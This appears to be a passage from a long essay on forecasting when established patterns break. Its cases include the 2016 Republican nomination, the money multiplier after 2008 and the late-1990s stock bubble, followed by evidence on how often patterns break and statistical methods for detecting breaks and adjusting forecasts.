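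That pattern had begun with a change of strategy. George McGovern won the Democratic nomination in 1972 and Jimmy Carter won it in 1976, both with little support from party leaders. Cohen and colleagues argue that the two were the only candidates who understood the new rules and competed for every delegate in every state. Hubert Humphrey skipped key primaries, hoping party leaders would nominate him anyway. By 1980 all the serious candidates had copied the winners, so the approach no longer favoured outsiders, and the candidates with the most backing tended to win.

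Donald Trump entered the Republican race in June 2015 with almost no insider support. On 16 July Noel wrote that Trump had "literally no chance of winning", a forecast he later reproduced in *The Party Decides*, a lecture named after the book. Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, initially gave Trump a 2% chance, according to Morris (2016). He compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, who had surged and collapsed in the previous contest. In early January Silver's estimate was still only 12 or 13%.

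Trump ran as a businessman who owed the Republican Party nothing, took a harder line on immigration than its leaders, and relied on constant news coverage. Wiltse found in *Making it Visible* that no sitting member of Congress had endorsed him before Iowa. He won the nomination, but Silver recalls in *How Trump conquered the Republican Party* that he lost Iowa and that a contested convention seemed plausible as late as April or May.

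A thin record may explain part of this error. Nine wins out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds, because insiders' favourites would still win nine in a row 13% of the time if their true success rate were 80%. The count also began just after the outsiders' victories. In the three contested nominations of the 1970s, insiders united behind a candidate twice and succeeded only once. In December 2015 The Christian Science Monitor's *The problem with predicting presidential elections* counted only eight real Republican contests and nine Democratic ones since 1972, and warned against drawing laws from them. Silver now gives much the same explanation, and adds that candidates' strategies were still evolving.

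Forecasters had also chosen one predictor over another without good evidence that it was better. Brookings' *Polls or Pols*, an earlier article by the same political scientists, reported that the last national poll before Iowa explained about 90% of what happened in the state contests from 1980. Endorsements did almost equally well, according to The Journalist's Resource. The two predictors disagreed in 2016, and because they had usually picked the same winner before, past results could not show which one to trust.

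Around New Year 2016 the neuroscientist Sam Wang, who runs the Princeton Election Consortium (2016), looked at past nominees' standings in the polls rather than their endorsements. Most had been first or second. Trump was the only Republican in the top two nationally and in both Iowa and New Hampshire, and his national lead of about 20 points was as large as Al Gore's in 2000. A lead that size had failed once, when Hillary Clinton lost to Barack Obama in 2008. Wang concluded that Trump was the most likely nominee if the past was any guide. His forecast also relied on a reference class, and Trump did win the nomination.

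Wang had dismissed Trump in July, however, because so many voters disliked him. He later wrote that Trump did not become recognisable as a serious contender until sometime between July and January. The University of Nebraska at Omaha's *UNO Political Scientist Predicted Trump as the Republican Nominee* describes a statistical model, built on past contests, that also picked Trump. But the model used the results from Iowa and New Hampshire, which nobody had in 2015.

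Chance must have played some part, because events with a 2% probability do happen. Trump's victory was ten times as likely if his true chance was 20% rather than 2%, so it is evidence against the lower figure but does not refute it. Silver calls the forecast the biggest mistake of his career and does not blame bad luck.

Noel defends the theory by arguing that insiders decide only when they agree. In Georgetown College's *Did the Parties Decide?* (2016), he admitted that the book had "clearly overstated" how easily a party could do this, and said of the Republicans: "Trump didn't win. The party lost." In *Party Versus Faction in the Reformed Presidential Nominating System* (2016), Cohen, Karol and colleagues blamed new political media, a flood of early money and conflict between factions. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the result. Noel's lecture also quotes the political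 scientist Dan Drezner, who suspected that Republican leaders had read the forecasts and concluded that they did not need to stop Trump. If so, the forecasts contributed to their own failure, but Drezner offered this only as a hypothesis.

The best warning was a fall in endorsements by party insiders, which was visible years earlier. In 2000, 73% of Republicans in Congress endorsed a candidate before Iowa. Wiltse's figures for later contests are 47% in 2008, 31% in 2012 and 40% in 2016, when 77% of Democrats in Congress did so. Cohen and colleagues had noticed the same hesitation among governors. By the 2000 caucuses, 28 of 30 Republican governors had endorsed a candidate, but shortly before the 2008 caucuses only 8 of 22 had. Many insiders had stopped making the endorsements that helped their favourites win. Mitt Romney still won in 2012 against weak opponents, and Trump was the first outsider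 strong enough to take advantage. A forecaster who tracked how many insiders were endorsing, as well as whom they endorsed, would have trusted the pattern less.

Trump won the 2016 Republican nomination while running against party insiders, but the old pattern of voters following insiders soon returned. Democratic insiders rallied behind Joe Biden in 2020, and their voters followed. Good Authority (2024) found that 48% of Republican governors and members of Congress had endorsed Trump by the 2024 Iowa caucuses. He then won almost every primary.

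### The Federal Reserve after 2008

The monetary base consists of currency plus the reserves that banks keep at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The money supply, in the common measure called M2, is currency plus most of the public's deposits. Textbooks connected the two with a ratio called the money multiplier:

M2 ÷ base = (1 + c) ÷ (c + r)

Here c is currency per dollar of deposits, and r is reserves per dollar of deposits. Reserves earned no interest, so banks held little more than the law required, and r stayed small. The multiplier drifted over the decades, but it never collapsed in half a century of monthly data. It seemed to follow that if the Federal Reserve greatly enlarged the base, the money supply would grow roughly in proportion, and prices would rise.

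In the financial crisis of 2008 the Federal Reserve started buying bonds and other assets on a huge scale and paid for them by creating reserves. The base doubled within months. In June 2009 the economist Arthur Laffer warned of rapidly rising prices, and in November 2010 about two dozen economists, investors and commentators wrote an open letter to the chairman, Ben Bernanke, saying that the purchases risked inflation and a debased currency. Approximate figures show how far the old ratio would have misled them:

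| | August 2008 | August 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | $0.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Reserves | $0.05 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| Monetary base | $0.85 trillion | $4.0 trillion |
| M2 | $7.8 trillion | $11.5 trillion |
| M2 ÷ base | 9 | 3 |

With a multiplier of 9, the 2014 monetary base would have meant an M2 of $36 trillion. M2 actually grew by a little under half in six years, a normal pace, and consumer prices rose by less than 2% a year on average from 2009 to 2019.

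The warnings proved wrong because banks kept the new reserves. In October 2008 the Federal Reserve began paying interest on reserves for the first time, and from December the rate was 0.25%, which was usually more than short-term government debt paid. Before the crisis, a bank holding idle reserves gave up the 5% or so it could have earned elsewhere, but now it gave up nothing. In the formula, c barely changed, while r rose from under 1% to about 27%. The multiplier had looked constant because banks had faced the same incentive throughout the period, which is Lucas's point about decision rules.

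Interest on reserves was probably not essential at first. The Bank of Japan created large reserves between 2001 and 2006 without paying interest on them, and banks held them anyway because market rates were near zero. The payments mattered more after 2015, when the Federal Reserve raised rates above 2% while banks still held more than $1.5 trillion in reserves. In January 2019 the Federal Reserve announced that it would keep operating with ample reserves, so the old multiplier did not return.

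Inflation rose in 2021 and peaked at 9.1% in June 2022, after another round of bond buying, and some of the earlier critics felt vindicated. But this time M2 itself had grown by about a quarter in a year, partly because the government was sending money directly to households. That is some evidence for watching the money supply, though it does not justify a forecast made from the monetary base a decade earlier.

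The record had hundreds of monthly observations, but nearly all came from a period when reserves paid nothing and other assets paid well above zero, so for this purpose they amounted to little more than one case. The main error was the choice of reference class. American data since the 1950s contained no episode of near-zero rates, but Japan had just been through one with flat prices, and American banks had piled up reserves in the late 1930s. Several economists, including Paul Krugman, reasoned from Japan and correctly expected low inflation. Chance doesn't explain the failure, because the ratio fell by two-thirds and stayed there for years.

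The signs were public by the time of the 2010 letter. Congress had passed a law in 2006 allowing the Federal Reserve to pay interest on reserves from 2011, and in October 2008 it brought the date forward. The Federal Reserve also published the level of reserves every week, which showed that banks were holding them.

### The new economy of the late 1990s

Robert Shiller's measure of share prices divides the price of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index by their average earnings over the previous ten years, adjusted for inflation. From the 1880s to the mid-1990s it averaged about 15. It reached about 33 in 1929 and 24 in 1966, and poor returns followed both times. In December 1996, with the ratio near 28, John Campbell and Shiller told the Federal Reserve's governors that the record pointed to poor returns over the next ten years.

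Optimists answered that the old ratios no longer applied. Some argued that computers and the internet had permanently raised profit growth. Others, such as James Glassman and Kevin Hassett in *Dow 36,000* (1999), said that investors had learned that shares were safe in the long run and would stop demanding extra return for risk. Glassman and Hassett therefore expected the Dow Jones index, then between 10,000 and 11,000, to more than triple, perhaps within a few years.

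The argument was coherent. In the simplest model of share prices:

price = next year's dividend ÷ (return investors require − growth rate of dividends)

If investors require a 7% return and dividends grow by 3% a year, a share is worth 25 times its dividend. If investors accept 5%, it is worth 50 times its dividend. So a real change in the return investors require could double prices and make the historical average a bad guide. But if investors went back to requiring 7%, prices would halve.

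The Shiller ratio reached 44 at the end of 1999. The S&P 500 then fell 49% between March 2000 and October 2002, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78%. Company earnings dropped about half in 2001. Investors still wanted to be paid for risk, and the extra growth had not appeared in profits. The supposed new pattern had lasted about five years. The Dow did not reach 36,000 until November 2021.

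The old ratios were only partly right, however. An investor who sold in December 1996 would have missed a doubling of the index, and even at the bottom in 2002 the S&P 500 was slightly higher, before adjusting for inflation, than on the day Campbell and Shiller spoke. The ratios' record also rested on less evidence than it seemed to, since 115 years of data contain only 11 separate ten-year periods.

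Some of the claimed changes were real. American productivity grew by about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, roughly twice the rate of the preceding two decades. Companies had also begun returning money to shareholders by buying back their own shares, which became legally safer in 1982. Buybacks lower dividends without making shares expensive, so the ratio of price to dividends had become a less reliable guide to valuation. Shiller's ratio has stayed above its old average since the 1990s except for some months around early 2009, which suggests a modest, lasting rise in its normal level, separate from the bubble. Chance can explain when the market turned, but given the earlier record, a fall from a ratio of 44 was not surprising.

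This episode differed from the Federal Reserve's in the evidence for the change. By 2009 the new interest payment was there for anyone to see, and so was data on banks responding to it. In 1999 the main evidence that investors now required lower returns was that prices were high, which was equally consistent with investors expecting prices to keep rising. The claim also had precedents. In October 1929, days before the crash, the economist Irving Fisher declared that share prices had reached "a permanently high plateau".

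## How often do established patterns break?

The hijackings of 2001, the 2016 nomination and the collapse of the money multiplier are well known because a trusted pattern failed. If forecasters relied on a thousand patterns and three failed, people would mostly write about those three. To find out how often patterns break, a researcher has to list the patterns and then count the breaks. Three studies did roughly this for economic statistics, technological records and share prices.

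### Economic relations

In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, Stock and Watson (1996) examined 76 monthly statistics on the American economy, including output, jobs, prices and interest rates. They chose series that matter to forecasters, without regard to whether they had been stable. They paired each series with each of the other 75, which gave 5,700 relations, and tested whether the first series in each pair (say, orders for durable goods) helped predict the second (say, employment) in the same way from 1959 to 1993.

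One of their tests splits the period at a date and measures how much the relation differs before and after it. It repeats this for every date in the middle 70% of the period and keeps the largest difference. Trying so many dates makes a large difference more likely to appear by chance, so the test needs a stricter threshold. Stock (2004), in *Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle*, explains that in the simplest case a change must reach 2.95 standard errors to count as a break, compared with 1.96 if the economist had known the date in advance.

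In the 1994 version of the paper, Stock and Watson report that this test showed a break in about 60% of the relations. Another test, which looks for gradual drift, showed instability in more than 70%. They set both to give false alarms for about 10% of stable relations. If the break test caught every unstable relation, and the unstable share is p, then:

0.6 = p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

This implies that about 56% of the relations were unstable, or more if the test missed some. But the 5,700 results are far from independent. The estimated break dates clustered around 1974–75 and 1980–81, so a few upheavals probably account for many of the breaks.

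Tests for a shift in a series' average rarely detected one. Most of the instability was in how strongly the series reacted to their own past and to each other, and Hendry argued that changes of that kind do little systematic harm to forecasts. Stock and Watson's results partly support him. They forecast the years 1979 to 1993 one month ahead with sixteen kinds of equation. Two-variable equations that let the relation drift gave the best forecasts for only 10% of pairs of series. For 57%, the best equation either had fixed coefficients or was re-estimated each month on all the data so far.

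Some of the changes did matter for forecasting. In 58% of the pairs, one series significantly helped predict the other over the whole period, but using it improved the forecasts after 1978 in only 38%. Stock gives the example of the gap between long-term interest rates and the Federal Reserve's short-term rate. Compared with forecasts of American growth that used only past growth, forecasts that used this gap had about half the squared error from 1971 to 1984, but two and a half times as much from 1985 to 1999.

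In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi (2021) reviews the later evidence and finds that instability is still widespread. But she shows that a model's forecasts can get worse without a break in its coefficients, and that a break doesn't always make them worse. The coefficient on a weak predictor can double and hardly affect the forecast, and forecasts can fail with every coefficient unchanged if the shocks get bigger. So 60% is a fair estimate of how often economic relations changed detectably over 35 years, but it is too high for how often those changes caused large forecast errors.

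### Technological trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, investigated how often technology leaps ahead of its trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would predict, and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, somebody reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

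The researchers counted discontinuities of at least ten years and classed those of at least a hundred years as large. They called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it. Of the 38 trends they investigated, 20 had a discontinuity, 15 had a large one, and 12 (32%) had one that was both large and robust.

That 32% is too high for technology in general. AI Impacts started from about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, and its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the result as a loose upper bound. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, used a much less biased sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He judged that 12 of them had seen a big discontinuity, and guessed that about four, or 8%, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. The figure is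 rough because he based his judgements mostly on encyclopedia entries.

What a trend measures also affects how often it jumps, as AI Impacts' counts show:

| What the trend measures | Trends | With a discontinuity | With a large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as the size of ships | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A physical quantity, such as the intensity of light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
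| Anything else | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The groups are small, but the difference is plausible. A builder who spends enough can push a single feature far beyond the previous record, as the Eiffel Tower's builders did with height, but usefulness depends on many things improving together. Nuclear weapons advanced the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

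The count also depends on which curve the researcher fits to the earlier data. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 relative to a linear or exponential trend, but none relative to a hyperbolic one, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

### Patterns that people can trade on

If shares with some feature tend to do well, investors who learn of this will buy them, which raises their price and leaves less to gain later, so the pattern weakens. But a pattern that was only a coincidence in the data would also weaken, and researchers who search enough data will find many coincidences.

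In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) separated the two explanations using 97 predictors of share returns from 80 published studies. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares that should do best and betting against the fifth that should do worst. They then compared this return across three periods: the years the original study covered, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication.

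McLean and Pontiff found that the average published predictor of stock returns earned 0.58% a month in the original data. Its returns were 26% lower after that data ended and 58% lower after publication. A coincidental pattern should fade as soon as the original data ends, even if nobody has read the study, so they treat 26% as the most that luck can explain. The share due to luck could be smaller, because some traders may have read early drafts. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published findings.

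Other evidence supports the second part of that explanation. After publication, investors traded the relevant shares more and bet more heavily against those predicted to do poorly. Returns also fell less when the shares involved were costly or risky to trade. Returns may have been falling anyway as trading became cheaper, but the drop was still 53% after the two economists removed any trend common to all the predictors.

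The exact split between luck and traders' responses is less certain. In a 2013 draft with 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff put the decline at about 10% before publication and 35% after it. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a later paper on published strategies, found that measures of overfitting (tailoring a strategy too closely to past data) help predict which ones fade. Both causes seem to matter, and traders' responses probably explain at least half of the decline.

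These figures describe an average loss of strength, and don't show how many of the 97 predictors failed altogether. They still give forecasters a reason to discount an impressive record. Journals publish predictors that have worked, so some on any list will have worked by luck. Similarly, political scientists took an interest in party insiders after the insiders' favourites had won nine nominations in a row.

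### False claims of novelty

Patterns do break, but people claim to be exceptions far more often than they are. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) asked the managers of 219 completed computing projects to rate from one to ten how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. In the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. In the study's model, a project rated ten has a 37% risk of an overrun of 76% or more, compared with 1% for a project rated one.

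In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared 59 projects that managers had scored seven or more for uniqueness with 6,219 others. They found an earlier project like each of the 59 in the same organisation or industry. One manager had given a ten to the installation of a standard warehouse program because it was the first in the Czech Republic, but the company already ran the program in nearly 1,000 other places. If 5% of such claims were true, the chance of finding no true ones among 59 would be about 5% (0.95⁵⁹).

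Seeing a project as unique may not cause overruns, even though the two are linked. The researchers interviewed managers after their projects had finished, so some may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. The researchers think the effect mostly runs from the belief to the overrun, but acknowledge that their data cannot rule out the reverse. They also found no link between perceived uniqueness and delays or benefits, though they had data on fewer projects for those outcomes.

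Finding a precedent is also easy if the standard is loose. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe managers who decided that text messaging was not unique because the telegraph, telephone and fax came before it. That is a good reason to look up how fast people adopted those technologies. But by the same standard, the attacks of 11 September had precedents, since people had hijacked planes before and al-Qaeda had used suicide bombers. A project can belong to a familiar class and still include an action that appears nowhere in the record. These results are therefore much better evidence that projects should not be exempted from their reference class than that unprecedented strategies don't exist.

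### Breaks without new strategies

Most of these counts do not record what caused a break, and many breaks had nothing to do with a new strategy. In AI Impacts' data, the Burj Khalifa was 90 years ahead of the trend in building height, but it was just a much taller skyscraper. The same data show that penicillin was a new treatment for syphilis, yet US deaths from the disease did not fall even ten years ahead of their trend.

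The causes of economic breaks are no easier to identify. American growth became much steadier in the mid-1980s, and one popular explanation was the Federal Reserve's tougher policy on inflation. Stock and Watson tested this by putting the old policy back into four models of the economy. The change in policy accounted for at most 26% of the fall in volatility, and in one estimate it made growth slightly more volatile. The rest came from smaller shocks or from changes in how firms and households behaved, but Stock and Watson could not determine which from the simulations.

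McLean and Pontiff come closest to isolating a strategy because they know when each predictor became public, but most of the traders they studied were copying a published idea. Their study shows how a pattern fades when many people adopt a strategy, but it doesn't measure how often somebody invents one. The rate at which patterns break could therefore be higher or lower than the rate at which people invent new strategies.

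### Using a base rate for breaks

A forecaster can still treat patterns themselves as cases. The reference class is then a set of similar patterns, and the base rate is how often they broke within some period. If b is the chance that the pattern has broken by the time of the event:

forecast = (1 − b) × chance if the pattern holds + b × chance if it has broken

Suppose an economic relation implies that some outcome is 90% likely, and that the forecaster would say 50% without it. If 56% of such relations break in 35 years, and the risk is the same every year, then b, the chance that the relation breaks before the event, is about 2.3% for an event one year away and 21% for one ten years away. The forecast falls to 89% for the first and 82% for the second. The constant risk is only an approximation because economic relations tend to break together, with many breaking in a decade like the 1970s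 and few in a quiet one.

The rate is much lower for leaps in technology. AI Impacts' trends averaged about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years, which would mean a chance of about 1% per decade. Much of the difference is due to definitions, since a relation can change detectably without a jump as large as a century's progress in one step. The estimate also depends on the starting date. Among the technologies that Sempere judged to have had a big discontinuity, it came an average of 1,055 years after the technology was first mentioned, but 88 years after 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. These averages imply rates of 0.1% and 1% a year. The 1% rate is the better guide to modern technology, because all but one of the discontinuities he dated came in 1850 or later.

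How often a pattern breaks should also depend on whether anybody gains from breaking it. Investors profit by trading on a predictor, which weakens it, so a published predictor is unlikely to keep its full strength for ten years. Chip companies gained by keeping to Moore's law, and it lasted for decades. Cost overruns on public works have persisted for 70 years, perhaps partly because promoters, like those of the Edinburgh trams, can win approval more easily with a low estimate.

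## How can a break be detected, and what should the forecast do then?

Before looking at the latest data, a forecaster can use the base rate for breaks to estimate the chance that a pattern has failed. The data can then raise or lower that estimate. How quickly it changes depends mostly on how large the change in the pattern is compared with ordinary variation, and on whether the forecaster knows when to look.

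Suppose a railway's passenger numbers have grown by an average of 10 million a year for 20 years, with chance variation of about 2 million a year (one standard deviation). The managers then introduce a kind of ticket that no railway has sold before, and growth rises to 14 million a year.

### Testing for a break

The managers know the date of the change, so they can use a test that the economist Gregory Chow described in 1960. They fit one model to the whole record, then separate models to the years before and after the new ticket. Two models always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit better by more than chance would explain:

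F = (extra squared error of the single model ÷ number of parameters that may change) ÷ error variance of the two models

When the only parameter is an average, F is the square of the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error. After two years of the new ticket, the difference is 4 and its standard error is 2 × √(1/20 + 1/2), or about 1.5, so F is about 7.3. This exceeds the threshold of about 3.8, which gives false alarms 5% of the time, so the managers can conclude that growth has changed.

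An outsider who has not heard about the ticket has to search for the date of the break, as Stock and Watson did, and so needs a higher threshold. For one parameter and a search over the middle 70% of the record, the threshold is 8.68 (Andrews 2003, *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*), so the outsider cannot call an F of 7.3 a break. The search leaves out the first and last 15% because one of the averages would rest on very few observations there. If growth stays at 14, the outsider will detect the break after four years, when its date has entered the middle 70% and F has reached about 13.

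These thresholds are reliable only in long records. In his 2012 lectures, *Structural Breaks*, Hansen searched for a break in a seven-parameter model of American GDP growth from 1960 to 2011. The test statistic was 27, which is significant at the 1% level according to the standard tables. Hansen then simulated series with the same explanatory variables and no break, and about 11% of them produced a statistic at least that large, so the evidence for a break was weak.

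The same data contained strong evidence that growth had become steadier. The variance of the model's errors fell from 14.8 to 4.9, and the best estimate for the date was the third quarter of 1983. But the date of even a clear break can be uncertain. One standard method gave a 90% confidence interval of only three quarters around that estimate, while another gave an interval from late 1980 to late 1993.

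A long record may contain several breaks. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed tests for this case and an efficient way to find the set of break dates that fits best. A forecaster mainly needs to find the last break. Hansen therefore suggests testing the whole record, splitting it at any break, and repeating the test on the later part until no further break appears.

A search for a break is weakest in the most recent years, which matter most to a forecaster. The last 15% of Hansen's GDP record covers nearly eight years. Andrews designed a separate test for the end of a record, which compares the latest errors with those in every earlier stretch of the same length. Hansen applied it to the final three years, just after the financial crisis, and found no convincing sign of a break.

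### Detection as the data arrive

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes an algorithm that updates the probability of a break with each new observation, whereas the tests above look back over a finished record. The algorithm tracks the run length, which is the time since the last break. For each possible run length, it calculates how likely the new observation is, given only the data since that break. It multiplies the result by the chance that the run continues or ends, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The forecast is an average of the forecasts for each run length, weighted by these probabilities.

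For the railway, suppose a break comes once in 25 years on average, and that growth after a break could take many values, with a standard deviation of 5 around the old average of 10. In the first year of 14, the likelihood of that figure is 0.027 without a break and 0.056 with one, so:

chance of a break = (0.04 × 0.056) ÷ (0.04 × 0.056 + 0.96 × 0.027) ≈ 8%

After a second year of 14, the chance is 36%, and after a third it is 77%. If ordinary variation were 1 million a year instead of 2 million, a single year of 14 would raise the chance to 95%.

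The forecaster has to supply the rate at which breaks occur, called the hazard rate. Adams and MacKay assumed an average gap between breaks of 250 trading days for share returns and 1,000 weeks for coal-mine disasters. A forecaster who expected the railway's growth to change only once a century would put the chance of a break at 45% after three years, instead of 77%. A base rate for breaks in similar patterns is useful because it can replace a guess at the hazard rate.

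Adams and MacKay tried the algorithm on rock measurements taken while drilling a well. The points where the run length fell to zero corresponded well with abrupt changes in the data. The error band widened after each of these points because the forecast then rested on few observations.

### Breaks that the tests miss

All of this works best when the average changes. Hendry showed why by breaking a forecast error into eight parts, including estimation error, a badly specified model and mistakes in the latest data. The two parts that come from a break are easiest to see for a single series that returns towards an average, m, with a fraction π of any gap remaining after each period. If the average changes to m* and the fraction to π* just after somebody makes a forecast, then:

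error = (1 − π*) × (m* − m) + (π* − π) × (latest value − m) + chance

In the earlier example, households spend 90% of their income on average and close a third of any gap from that average each year, so π is 2/3. If the average falls to 85%, the first term makes every forecast about 1.7 points too high. If the average stays at 90% but households start closing half the gap each year, only the second term matters. The forecast is then 0.3 points too high after a year in which they spent 92%, and 0.3 too low after a year in which they spent 88%. These errors roughly cancel, so the change is hard to find.

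Hendry tested how hard breaks are to detect by simulating two linked series 1,000 times, with 120 observations each and a break halfway. The break reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients that determined how each series responded to its own past and to the other series, but both series still averaged zero. He used the test threshold for a known break date, which made detection easier. The tests still detected this large change less than 25% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from false alarms alone.

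A test that finds no break is therefore weak evidence that people are still following their old strategies. For example, a rival railway might start matching every fare cut the first railway makes, but passenger numbers would look the same as before in years without fare cuts.

### Why a fitted model stays wrong

Even a forecaster who suspects a level shift may keep using a model that fits the old data. The table compares two forecasts of the railway's growth, leaving out chance variation. One uses the average of all past years. The other, the simplest robust forecasting device, assumes that next year's growth will equal this year's.

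| Year | Actual growth | Average of past years | Error | Latest growth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 21 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 22 | 14 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 14 | 0 |
| 23 | 14 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 14 | 0 |
| 24 | 14 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 14 | 0 |

Both forecasts miss the shift when it happens. The latest-growth rule is right a year later, while the average is still 2 too low after 20 years of the new growth. If the managers had introduced the ticket halfway through year 21, that year's growth would have been 12, and the rule would have taken two years to be right again.

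Economic models often do worse than a plain average because they assume that a series will return to its old level. *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems* (Hendry, 2005) illustrates this with figures based on the British demand for narrow money, which is mostly cash and current accounts. Suppose people hold 100 units and each quarter close a tenth of any gap between their holdings and the amount they want. If the amount they want then jumps to 150, their holdings rise by 5 in the first quarter, 4.5 in the second and 4.05 in the third.

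The old model still uses 100 as the normal level, so it predicts no change for the first quarter, a fall of 0.5 for the second, when holdings stand at 105, and a fall of 0.95 for the third. Holdings are actually rising, and its forecast is 5 units too low every quarter. The latest-change rule is also 5 units too low in the first quarter, but only about half a unit too high after that. Chance variation in Hendry's example is about 1.5 units, so a half-unit error would be hard to notice.

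### What the rule costs

If nothing has changed, the latest-growth rule adds error, because it treats each year's chance variation as if it were permanent. One freak year of 14, followed by a return to 10, makes the rule wrong by 4 in both years. In general, if s is the standard deviation of yearly growth and n is the number of past years:

squared error of the average = s² × (1 + 1/n) + bias²

squared error of the latest-growth rule = 2s²

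The rule therefore wins when the bias is larger than about one standard deviation of ordinary variation, which is 2 for the railway. This table compares typical errors (the square roots of these quantities) with 21 years of past data:

| Forecast | No break | One year after a shift from 10 to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of past years | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Latest growth | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Halfway between the two | 2.3 | 3.0 |

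A forecaster who is unsure whether a break has happened has good reason to combine the two forecasts. Combining them loses little accuracy if growth hasn't changed, and avoids most of the error if it has.

Hendry cites a comparison of methods on the Norwegian central bank's data that shows the same trade-off. Over a single stretch of twelve quarters, the bank's model forecast well and the latest-change rule did worst. When researchers split the same period into three stretches of four quarters, and so made more forecasts after breaks, the rule came first more often than any other method. The researchers also gave the bank's model the true future values of its outside variables, an advantage no real forecaster has.

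### Intercept correction

A forecaster can instead keep an economic model and correct the level of its forecasts. *Seeing into the Future*, a chapter of Castle and Hendry's book *Modelling our Changing World* (2019), describes intercept correction, which adds a recent forecast error to the next forecast. In the money example, the old model's first-quarter forecast was 5 too low. Adding 5 to its second forecast of −0.5 gives 4.5, the correct value.

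Adding the last error to the next forecast works because errors persist. If the last error was only chance, this correction makes the next forecast worse. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) simulated series with a break halfway through and compared averages of two forecasts with and without a correction for past errors. After the break, a fixed correction cut the average squared error by 45% when the break had made errors more persistent, but raised it by 11% when the break had made them less persistent.

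### How much old data to keep

A forecaster can also refit the model on recent data only. This removes the bias but leaves fewer observations, so the estimates are noisier. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that keeping some data from before the break is often best.

For an average, the trade-off is:

squared error of the estimate = (shift × share of old data)² + s² ÷ (number of years used)

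Suppose the railway has had the new ticket for four years. Using those years alone gives a squared error of 4 ÷ 4 = 1. If growth had moved only from 10 to 11, adding four old years would lower this to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. But with the shift from 10 to 14, adding even one old year raises it to 0.64 + 0.8 = 1.44. Old data are more useful when the shift is small, when few observations have come in since, or when the series has become noisier.

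This calculation requires the date and size of the break, which a forecaster usually has to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore also tried methods that need neither. One, cross-validation, fits the model to data from each of many possible starting dates onward and keeps the date that would have given the best forecasts of the last part of the record. Another averages the forecasts from all the starting dates.

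In 5,000 simulations of each case, these two methods had squared errors two or three percent higher than those of a model fitted to all the data when there was no break. Averaging across starting dates did particularly well when there was a small break. Estimating the date first was usually better when a large break changed how strongly one series depended on another. The methods differed in this way because the estimated dates were less accurate for small breaks. For a break after observation 25 of 100, the average estimate was 24 if the break was large but 16 if it was small.

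Hansen concluded from the same simulations that forecasters should split the record at the estimated break and use only the data after it, because more elaborate methods gain little. That is good advice for a large break. For a small one, averaging does better in the simulations because the forecaster can't tell where to split. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, suggest a compromise that keeps all the data but weights each interval between breaks differently. In their simulations, this produces smaller errors than using a single window.

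*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) tests models that forecast one series from a few factors shared by many others. In simulations, choosing the rolling window from the data barely increased forecast errors when the relation between the factors and the series was stable, and cut them by at least 28% when it was not.

*SynForecast* (2026) tested forecasting methods on 300 artificial monthly series, each in two versions that were identical until one jumped by three times the typical standard deviation. A neural network that used only the last 18 months was almost unaffected by older jumps but forecast badly when the jump fell within those months. A method that repeats the value from the same month of the previous year was unaffected by jumps more than a year old. A smoothing method fitted to the whole history lost a little accuracy after any jump at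 least six months old, and it handled a jump exactly six months old far better than the other two methods did.

### Keeping error bands honest

A forecast usually comes with a range as well as a single number, and a break can make the range far too narrow. Conformal prediction is a popular way to build such ranges. The forecaster finds the size that about 90% of past errors did not exceed, then adds it to and subtracts it from the new forecast. The range will contain the outcome about 90% of the time if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, but this guarantee no longer holds after a break.

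Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range after every outcome. Here α is the miss rate the forecaster wants, say 10%, and αₜ is the rate used to set the range at time t:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ)

The term "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. With their γ of 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range. Each success raises it by 0.05 points, so nine successes cancel one miss.

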